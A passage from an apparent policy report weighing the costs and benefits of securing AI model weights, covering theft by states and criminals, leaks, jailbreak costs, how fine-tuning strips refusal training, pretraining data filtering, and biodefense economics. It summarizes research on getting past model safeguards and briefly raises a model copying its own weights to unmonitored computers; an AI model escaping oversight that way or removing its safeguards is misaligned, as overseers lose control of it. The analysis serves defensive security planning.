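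**Careless deployment.** A state that steals a model has to operate it safely without the developer's monitoring or knowledge of the model's faults. The state may give the model control over important systems, remove safety training that gets in the way, or let the model do research with little supervision. Criminals can be careless too, but they run fewer copies and control fewer important systems.

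Pilz and colleagues argue that when more actors have a dangerous capability, coordination becomes harder and the chance of accidents rises. But a state that steals a model might otherwise have used its own model just as carelessly, so we should count only the risk that the theft adds. Theft could reduce the risk if the stolen model is better behaved than the one it replaces. It probably increases the risk when the stolen model is much more capable than any the thief has handled before.

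Banerjee also raises the possibility that a model could steal its own weights by copying them to computers that nobody monitors. The tiers of human attackers don't cover this case, and open-weight models are not a substitute for the stolen model, because the danger comes from that particular model's goals. A full estimate would need to treat this case separately.

### When a state's copy reaches criminals

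After a state steals weights, it could sell them, a spy could pass them on, or criminals could steal them from a less careful owner. A theft by an OC5 attacker would then lead to the kind of misuse we normally associate with OC3 attackers.

Banerjee suggests that other states might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model, though he doubts it would be worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He thinks a state probably wouldn't publish the weights, because admitting to the theft would harm it diplomatically. The original developer could identify its model, for example by training it to respond to a secret phrase.

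Suppose the yearly chance of state theft is 25%, the middle estimate above, and a tenth of these thefts lead to a leak four months later. Criminals would then have a 2.5% yearly chance of getting the model through such a leak, compared with a 5% chance of stealing it themselves. The table uses an assumed $20 million of extra harm per month if one group has the model and $100 million if anyone can download it.

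| Open-weight lag | Expected yearly harm from direct theft by criminals | From leaks, if they reach one group | From leaks, if they are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $6 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12 months | $12 million | $4 million | $20 million |

With a six-month lag, a leak to one group adds little because the criminals gain only two months. With a twelve-month lag, it adds a third as much as direct theft. If the leak is public, state theft contributes nearly as much to crime as theft by criminals when the lag is six months, and more when it is twelve. In that case, some of the benefit of SL4 and SL5 would come from preventing ordinary crime, even though these levels are designed to stop states.

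### What a shorter lag does to the comparison

A shorter open-weight lag reduces the harm that a theft adds, because the thief has the capability for less time before everyone else gets it. It also increases the harm that happens without any theft, because others can use the capability sooner and defenders have less of what AISI calls "preparation time".

The next example covers the first year after a developer releases a model with a new dangerous ability. It uses the same 5% chance that a criminal group steals the weights. If the theft happens, the group does $20 million of extra harm a month until open-weight models catch up. After that, open-weight models cause $100 million of harm a month across all users. All of these figures are invented except the catch-up lags. The last column uses the earlier break-even condition to show how large a cut in all harm would match a security package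 that halves the chance of theft.

| Open-weight lag | Theft harm (T) | Other harm (B) | Total | Cut in all harm that matches halving theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $3 million | $900 million | $903 million | 0.2% |
| 6 months | $6 million | $600 million | $606 million | 0.5% |
| 9 months | $9 million | $300 million | $309 million | 1.5% |
| 12 months | $12 million | $0 | $12 million | 50% |

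When the lag falls from six months to three, the harm from theft halves, but total harm rises by almost half. A developer might reasonably conclude that its weights need less protection against criminals, but a government should conclude that society needs more. The last row is extreme because the table stops after a year, and the other harm would begin in month 13 unless society had used the time to prepare.

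These numbers cover only misuse by criminals who steal the weights themselves. A state that steals an unreleased model can use it before its release as well as during the lag between that release and a comparable open-weight model, and it keeps the results of any research it does in that time. A short lag therefore weakens the case for SL3 more than the case for SL4 or SL5, although the higher levels also cost far more.

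## What do defenses built into the model still do after theft?

API safeguards do not apply to a stolen copy of the weights, so the only remaining defenses are the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and any gaps the developer left in its knowledge.

Experiments so far suggest that m, the share of harm from theft that remains despite these in-model defenses, is very close to 1 for a state, because restoring the missing ability costs little. It is probably well below 1 only for people with little money and few skills, and mainly in biology.

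### What API safeguards do before a theft

What a thief gains depends on how much the API safeguards were helping. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer and colleagues, estimates this for novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The calculation, called an uplift model, uses two curves. One is p(t), the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time t. The other is f(t), which describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The yearly risk is

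**R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, including those who soon give up. The developer calculates R with and without the AI model, and the difference is the model's uplift. (The printed formula for the case without AI uses the curve for an unprotected model, apparently a misprint.)

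Safeguards make an attacker slower. Suppose a novice needs answers to r requests and can use Q answers per day, so the work takes r/Q days with an unprotected model. If getting around the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

**p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)**

In the paper's example, a novice can use at most three answers a day, so one who needs 60 answers would take 20 days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days (an invented figure), the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 60, and many will have given up by then.

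The developer measures E(r) by paying people to get around the safeguards and timing them. A separate group works out how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time.

The table uses invented numbers because the settings behind the paper's charts are on an interactive website. The assumption is that evading the safeguards doubles the time an attack takes.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance of success without the model | With the model and API safeguards | With the model and no safeguards |
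|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 70% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 4 months | 20% | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |
| 8 months | 10% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| Average | | 0.37% | 1.35% | 3.8% |

With ten attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the expected damage per year is $3.7 million without the model, $13.5 million with the safeguarded model and $38 million with the unsafeguarded one. The model therefore adds $9.8 million with safeguards and $34.3 million without them, so the safeguards prevent 71% of the harm it would add.

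### What changes when someone steals the weights

For anyone with a stolen copy, E(r) falls to zero and the last column of the table applies. Expected yearly harm rises by $2.45 million if one of the ten attackers has the copy, and by $24.5 million if it leaks to all ten. The last column assumes a model that answers every request, so the thief first has to remove the model's refusals, which is cheap.

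Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit, because novices need time to make progress. The developer allows itself one month to respond and can cut off access to the model if nothing else works. A theft also removes the safeguards, but the developer can't patch the stolen copy or cut off access to it. The risk keeps rising until it levels off near where it would be without safeguards.

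The uplift model applies better to a leak than to the original theft, since it covers people with under $30,000, who are unlikely to steal a frontier model themselves. It doesn't cover states, because it assumes a fixed number of independent attempts and that AI helps only by saving time, whereas a state can put hundreds of specialists on one project. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

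The measured cost of jailbreaking a model gives some idea of what a thief saves by having the weights. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes tests that ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or hacking.

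| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

These figures are based on a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools. They measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not its market price. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

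If a model costs $58 to jailbreak, its safeguards provided almost no protection, so a thief gains little by removing them. A novice might even find a stolen copy more expensive to use than the jailbroken original. At $4 per chip-hour, the 35 chips needed to hold a model the size of Kimi K3 cost $140 an hour, so a budget of $30,000 would last about 214 hours.

For the two stronger models, $14,000 is nearly half of a novice's budget but only 1.4% of the $1 million RAND allows for an OC3 operation. Criminals would gain more from escaping monitoring, bans and patches than from saving this money once. If each jailbreak cost $14,000 and the developer blocked it after a month (an invented figure), a year of steady access would cost $168,000.

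Anthropic relies on separate classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, because a company checking its own code may ask for the same things as an attacker. A thief can run the stolen model without these classifiers.

### Why refusal training offers little protection

A developer trains a model to refuse by adjusting its weights after it has learned about a subject, so the knowledge is still there and a thief can recover it with fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) states that attackers can consistently undo existing methods of this kind within several hundred fine-tuning steps. A step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

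More elaborate training methods are meant to make the protection harder to remove. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad answers, then trains the model not to give them. O'Brien and colleagues tested both and found that the protection from circuit breaking quickly disappeared even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a thief could remove it without any dangerous data.

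### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most durable in-model defense so far is to prevent the model from learning the material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages:

- A program searches each document for terms that are common in writing on dangerous biology, and approves documents with fewer than two of them. This clears about 92% of the main training data.
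- A small AI model reads the rest and decides which documents to remove.

The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, with and without filtering, and tested them on fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On the version that is harder to pass by guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

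The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best protections added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

This resistance is much less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing time if the attacker already has the data.

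Getting good data may cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues say the texts and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars. Data on real weapons could be even harder to get. But nobody knows how good the data has to be, and a thief might manage with a rough collection of scientific papers.

A thief can also supply the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. A filtered model performed well when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made this approach less effective, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. They point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model's help. That is fair for simple facts, but a capable model could still combine information from many papers or explain it to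 a novice. The thief could also get some of the missing facts from an unfiltered open-weight model.

Adding misleading biology documents to the training data didn't work better. It often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing test answers.

### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Filtering reduces the abilities of larger models more, but restoring those abilities may still take little training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine, which did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. In their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold slowdown in training would. That figure reflects how little the models learned about medicine and doesn't measure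 how much training it would take to teach them later.

Maiwald and colleagues measured how much ability a model loses when proteins from viruses are left out of its training data, and what it takes to restore that ability. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict the properties of proteins. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, increasing model size improved the filtered models' performance on viral proteins by only 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models' performance. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much.

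The protection was uneven. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost no loss. Retraining the largest model on the missing proteins restored its lost ability for $47 to $79.

| Model size | Computing needed to restore the lost ability (billions of billions of operations) |
|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million parameters | 4.1–4.6 |
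| 3 billion parameters | 14–24 |

Nobody has published the same experiment on a frontier model, but the two studies allow a rough guess. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so multiplying the $50 by 400 gives about $20,000. This may be too high, because Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The protein models suggest a higher cost. Training the largest one took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Restoring its lost ability took 0.25% to 0.42% of that. The same share of a $200 million training run is $500,000 to $850,000.

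Both estimates are within the $1 million budget of an OC3 group, though the higher one would use up most of it. A state could easily afford either. The estimates exclude the cost of data and of people who know how to retrain a model with trillions of parameters.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical goal is to make undoing it burdensome. In the studies they review, filtering training data works best when it removes a whole area of science, and less well for narrow topics or general behavior such as toxic language. Hacking is especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

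### What Moonshot's filter did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best test of filtering hacking-related material out of training data comes from an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it is in much the same position as a thief. Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data this way because it didn't want the model's open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

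On Moonshot's internal hacking test, the released model solved 81% of tasks, and a similar version trained without filtering solved 90.5%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of the unfiltered version's 57.5-point improvement over Kimi K3.

The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot started too late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed*, says the new model shares its predecessor's base. Moonshot removed material from a later stage of training and from the practice tasks that followed, so the base had probably already learned a good deal about hacking. General coding practice may also teach a model to find flaws in software.

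In Moonshot's test, the model gets a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A real criminal also has to choose a victim, get in without being noticed and make money from the attack, so the drop from 90.5% to 81% doesn't mean that criminals would do 10% less damage.

The effect on harm also depends on how many flaws the attacker needs to exploit. The next table treats the test scores as chances of success and assumes that the flaws are independent.

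| What the attacker needs | Success without filtering | Success with filtering | Share of successes that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three flaws | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99% |
| One particular flaw | 90.5% | 81% | 90% |
| Five flaws in a row | 61% | 35% | 57% |

The same filter could prevent almost no attacks or more than 40% of them. Attacks by criminals who can choose among many victims are closer to the first row, while an attack on one well-defended network may be closer to the last.

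Scores on different tests also may not be comparable. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, which tracks milestones on the way to a working attack. A model that often gets halfway may score fairly well on such a test without being much use to a criminal.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests should instead measure how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with conventional tools. Such a study would be a much better basis for estimating m. It would need filtered, unfiltered and retrained versions of the model, and nobody seems to have done it for a frontier model.

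### A range for m

In the absence of such a study, we can estimate m from two judgments. Let u be the chance that the thief restores the missing ability, and let e be the fraction by which the defense cuts the harm from theft if the ability stays missing. Then

**m = 1 − (1 − u)e**

The value of e should apply to the extra harm from the theft, not to all the harm the thief does with the model. In the earlier example, a criminal group does $30 million of damage a month with a stolen model and $10 million with an open-weight one. If filtering cuts the first figure by 10%, to $27 million, the extra harm falls from $20 million to $17 million, a cut of 15%. Filtering can therefore cut the extra harm by a larger percentage than it cuts the total, provided the group can't get the missing knowledge just as easily from the open-weight model.

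The estimates for u below are judgments. A novice may not know how to retrain a large model, though AI coding tools make this less of an obstacle. A criminal group could hire someone, and a state has specialists, data and chips.

| Thief | u: low, middle, high | m for biology: low, middle, high | m for hacking: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a leaked copy | 10%, 25%, 50% | 0.28, 0.63, 0.85 | 0.64, 0.93, 1.00 |
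| Criminal group | 50%, 70%, 90% | 0.60, 0.85, 0.97 | 0.80, 0.97, 1.00 |
| State | 90%, 95%, 100% | 0.92, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.96, 1.00, 1.00 |

For biology, the table uses values of e from 30% to 80%, with a central value of 50%. The high value is based on how little the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* knew, and the low value on how well they used information they were given. For hacking, e ranges from 1% to 40%, with a central value of 10%, based on the Kimi comparison. Refusal training adds nothing to these values because it is so easy to remove.

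The novice row applies only if nobody shares a retrained copy. Casper and colleagues say people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. If a stolen model leaked to 20 capable people, and each had a 10% chance of restoring the missing ability and publishing the result, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. Novices could then download the restored version, and m would be close to 1 for them too.

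The range also applies only for a limited time, because retraining gets cheaper. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* makes the same point about other measures that raise the cost of acquiring an AI capability. A criminal group that can't afford to restore a stolen model's biology knowledge this year may be able to next year, though by then the model will be less far ahead of free ones.

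### What in-model defenses cost

The direct cost of filtering is small. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% of the training computation, which would be about $1.7 million for a $200 million training run. The share should be smaller for a larger model, because checking a document takes the same amount of computation however large the model is.

The earlier invented example had $60 million of expected yearly harm from theft by criminals and $40 million from theft by leading states. The next table assumes that all of this harm comes from either biology or hacking, and uses the unrounded middle values of m.

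| Type of harm | Harm averted | Benefit-cost ratio at $1.7 million | Ratio if the developer also loses $10 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | $10 million | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Hacking | $2 million | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The lost revenue is also an invented figure, equal to 1% of sales for a company with $1 billion in annual revenue. It matters far more than the cost of running the filter. A biology filter may hardly affect sales at a company whose customers mostly write software. But removing hacking knowledge could make a coding model worse at finding security flaws, which would reduce the developer's sales and leave its customers with less secure software.

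The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed more than 8% of the training documents, many of them harmless. O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage to unrelated skills, but they warn that standard tests might not show all the effects. They expect better classifiers to remove fewer harmless documents.

A failed filter can also be expensive. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover the failure until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. A 5% chance of repeating a $200 million run (an invented figure) adds $10 million to the expected cost.

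These ratios leave out benefits that don't depend on theft. A model that never learned dangerous biology is also safer if someone jailbreaks it through the API. For an open-weight developer such as Moonshot, filtering lowers B rather than T, since anyone can download the weights without stealing them.

A developer that filters its public model may still want an unfiltered one for vaccine researchers or security teams, but training both separately could nearly double the training cost. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part and have both versions from one training run, but a thief will prefer the complete one. If the developer keeps it on the same servers as the filtered version, m could be close to 1 even for a thief who doesn't know how to retrain a model.

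## How much harm does biodefense avert for its cost?

Building vaccine factories before the next pandemic would avert roughly six dollars of expected harm for every dollar spent if we count outbreaks of every origin, but less than one cent if we count only attacks that use a stolen AI model.

### Where biodefense enters the calculation

Societal defenses lower r, the share of all harm that remains. Some biodefenses do this by making an attack less likely to succeed. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check who the customer is and whether the ordered sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen.

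Other biodefenses make an outbreak less damaging. Metagenomic monitoring, which sequences all the genetic material in a sample such as wastewater, can reveal a new pathogen early. Respirators and germicidal ultraviolet light slow its spread, and fast vaccination ends the outbreak sooner.

DNA screening can't stop a virus from jumping from an animal to a person, but measures that limit damage, such as vaccines, work whatever the outbreak's origin. Suppose, for illustration, that screening stops 30% of attacks and vaccines cut the damage of any outbreak by 10%. Then r, the share of harm that remains, is 0.63 (0.7 × 0.9) for deliberate attacks and 0.9 for natural outbreaks.

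### What vaccine capacity costs and averts

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates that the world can expect to lose $712 billion a year to pandemics. The paper uses records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate what share of epidemics are large, and the last 20 years of those records to estimate how often epidemics now occur. This gives about a 1% chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19. Deaths, valued at a worldwide average of $1.3 million per life, make up 73% of the expected loss. The rest is lost economic output and lost schooling.

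The proposed program would cost $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year. It would let the world vaccinate 70% of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than in the baseline. The baseline is already fairly ambitious, because the world still builds factories as fast as it can once a pandemic starts. Compared with this baseline, the program would add $539 billion of benefits and $35 billion of costs in present value through the next major pandemic, a benefit-cost ratio of about 15.

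Comparing biodefense with weight security requires yearly figures. Glennerster and colleagues estimate the present value of losses from the next major pandemic at $8.4 trillion. Dividing the extra benefit of $539 billion by those losses gives q, the fraction by which the program cuts harm, as about 6.4%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted per year | 6.4% × $712 billion | $46 billion |
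| Cost per year | 4% interest on $60 billion, plus $5 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Benefit-cost ratio | $46 billion / $7.4 billion | 6.2 |

The yearly ratio differs from the study's 15 for two main reasons. It leaves out the income from renting the factories to drug companies between pandemics, which Glennerster and colleagues expect to cover 70% of the capacity's cost. With that income, the yearly ratio would be about 21. But it also includes the benefit in later pandemics, on the assumption that the factories would cut losses by the same 6.4% each time, whereas the study covers only the next pandemic.

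Returns diminish as the program grows. A half-size program with $30 billion of up-front spending has a net benefit of $303 billion. The next $30 billion adds $201 billion to the net benefit, and a further $53 billion adds another $201 billion. Each step is worth its cost in the model, although Glennerster and colleagues warn that a very large program might run into limits the model leaves out.

Improving basic health systems may avert even more harm per dollar. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates that raising human and animal health systems to minimum international standards would cost $250 billion over a century, or $2.5 billion a year. It uses a World Bank estimate that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Cutting the $712 billion yearly loss by 20% would avert about $142 billion a year, or 57 times the cost. That is probably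 too optimistic, since nobody has measured the 20%, but the benefit would still be more than 5 times the cost if the true effect were a tenth as large.

### How much does AI raise the risk?

The best experimental evidence comes from a randomized trial in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had no human help; about half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off.

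Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect from those models.

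It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, only 29 began their final attempt with a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Better advice might not raise everyone's success rate to 41%, though, because the people with workable plans may also have been more capable than the others.

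AI already helps novices much more with computer-based work than it did in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. The gap may reflect the difficulty of hands-on work. But in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on that difficulty, because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

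Trained scientists are a concern as well as novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Trained scientists may gain less from basic instructions than novices, but they also have less left to learn.

Forecasters have tried to estimate a yearly risk from this kind of evidence. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would kill more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, the median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI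 to do that after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

The results of the laboratory trial then lowered risk estimates slightly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people who did not yet know the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. After learning the results, the median respondent lowered their estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%, but would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely. Before learning the results, a quarter of respondents had put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter had put it at 1% or more.

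### From capabilities to deaths

The expected loss from an epidemic depends on both its probability and the number of people it would kill. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models this loss for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. It multiplies six estimates: the number of people with a given level of education, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also carry out the rest of the plan, the share who would try in a given year, the probability that a release would become an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

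Righetti's scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The number of people with the necessary ability rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths increase from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave a lower median estimate of 8,000 deaths with AI. Neither estimate accounts for new safeguards.

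Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, but this figure can't be compared directly with the $712 billion from natural pandemics. Righetti uses a US value of $8.75 million per life, nearly seven times the worldwide value that Glennerster and colleagues use, and leaves out economic damage.

Comparing deaths avoids the problem. The figures from Glennerster and colleagues imply about 240,000 pandemic deaths in an average year, after removing the assumed future growth in the value of a life. Righetti's figure of 12,000 is 5% of that. AI-aided attacks by lone attackers therefore add about 5% of the $712 billion, or $36 billion a year.

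### Which outbreaks should count?

Laboratory accidents also add to the expected loss. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an estimate that accidents in US research on potential pandemic pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a global pandemic each year, and they assume that a quarter of this research takes place in the United States. The same source gives 4 million to 80 million deaths for an influenza outbreak that starts in a laboratory. These figures imply between 320 and 320,000 deaths a year worldwide. A middle value of 10,000 deaths adds about $30 billion a year.

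The second number is the part of the AI risk that comes from theft. In Righetti's scenario, any would-be attacker can use the model without safeguards. A theft creates that situation only if the weights become public, and only until an open-weight model catches up. Suppose criminals or other non-state attackers have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights and always publish them at once, and that an open-weight model catches up six months later. Theft then accounts for 2.5% of the $36 billion, or $0.9 billion a year. The 5% and the six months are middle estimates from earlier sections, though the six months comes from tests of hacking and may be wrong for biology.

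| Outbreaks that count as a benefit | Expected yearly loss | Loss averted by vaccine capacity | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural outbreaks | $712 billion | $46 billion | 6.2 |
| Natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and AI-aided attacks | $778 billion | $50 billion | 6.7 |
| AI-aided attacks by lone attackers | $36 billion | $2.3 billion | 0.3 |
| Attacks aided by a stolen model | $0.9 billion | $57 million | 0.008 |

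The last row leaves out states and organized groups that might use a stolen model for their own weapons. But the expected loss from theft would have to be more than 100 times as large to justify the cost of the factories alone.

A government deciding whether to build these defenses should use the second row, since a death from natural influenza matters as much as one from an attack. But if it would build them anyway to prepare for natural pandemics, they are already part of the baseline, and the risk of weight theft adds almost nothing to the case for building them. AI-aided attacks increase the total expected loss by about 5%, which may justify a slightly larger program.

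The government could also split the cost between budgets. Protection against AI-aided attacks accounts for 4.6% of the benefits, so an AI safety budget might pay 4.6% of the cost, or about $340 million a year. Each budget would then have the same benefit-cost ratio of 6.7. This can help two departments agree, but it doesn't change whether the program is worth buying or show that $340 million alone would buy anything useful. Spending on secure software raises the same question of who should pay for shared benefits.

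Few companies would pay for the factories, because almost all the benefits go to other people. Countries are also tempted to leave the cost to others, but the temptation is weaker for large ones. Glennerster and colleagues find that the United States would gain $61 billion from a program for its own population even if no other country took part.

### How much could DNA screening be worth?

DNA screening does not help against natural outbreaks, so its value depends much more on uncertain estimates of the risk from deliberate attacks.

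The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought a package of safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The median expert put the yearly chance of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept frontier weights closed and protected their models against jailbreaks, and if the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Of these measures, only screening still hinders an attacker who has stolen weights.

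We can estimate the most that screening would be worth. Suppose it accounts for a fifth (an invented share) of the reduction, or 0.17 percentage points a year.

| Deaths in a major epidemic | Deaths averted per year | Value at $1.3 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the survey's minimum) | 170 | $221 million |
| 2.5 million (Righetti's central estimate) | 4,250 | $5.5 billion |

If we count only deaths, worldwide screening would be worth its cost at under $221 million a year but not at over $5.5 billion. Between those figures, whether it is worth it depends on how deadly the epidemic would be.

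Respirators, ultraviolet light and early detection are easier to justify on cost because they also help with natural outbreaks. A measure that costs $1 billion a year pays for itself if it cuts the $778 billion loss from all outbreaks by 0.13%.

### Can we trust estimates of such rare events?

The case for vaccine capacity holds even if the estimated harm from natural pandemics is much too high. Glennerster and colleagues changed their assumptions one at a time until the program stopped being worthwhile, and found that pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer than they assumed. The yearly calculation above has a smaller margin and breaks even at an expected loss of $115 billion, about a sixth of their estimate.

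Their estimate could also be too low, because they cap a pandemic's severity at the highest credible death toll for the 1918 flu. Removing the cap doubles the expected loss to about $1.5 trillion a year, because a few extreme pandemics account for much of the total.

The estimates for AI-aided attacks are much weaker, since nobody has caused an epidemic this way. Righetti's 90% range with AI runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. The central figure of 14,000 is the median of the simulated results. An expected loss should use their average, which is higher because there is a small chance of very many deaths. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), AI adds about 50,000 deaths a year on average instead of 12,000. Vaccine capacity then has a ratio of about 1.3, counting only AI-aided attacks.

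Righetti's central estimate also rises from 14,000 to about 50,000 deaths a year if AI can help attackers find new viruses that could cause a pandemic. There is less evidence for this ability. Researchers reported in 2025 that they used an AI model to design new viruses that infect bacteria, but the blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, compares the result to a language model reciting a famous poem that appeared many times in its training data.

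These corrections could make vaccine capacity a reasonable response to AI-aided attacks, but it would still be a poor response to theft, with a ratio of only about 0.03.

### Would the defenses arrive in time, and against the right agent?

Vaccine factories take time to build. If the benefits start three years after the spending, discounting at 4% lowers the ratio for natural outbreaks from 6.2 to 5.5, a small drop for a program meant to last decades. But factories that open in 2030 can't help with an attack in 2027, and a thief's six-month head start will be over long before they open. This delay is a reason to build defenses before a dangerous model exists. It is also the best argument for using weight security to gain time, in line with Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer.

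An attacker can also choose an agent that the defenses don't cover. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so the capacity to vaccinate billions of people is little help against it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that better health systems would cut ordinary biological risks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because someone trying to kill everyone would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical treatment.

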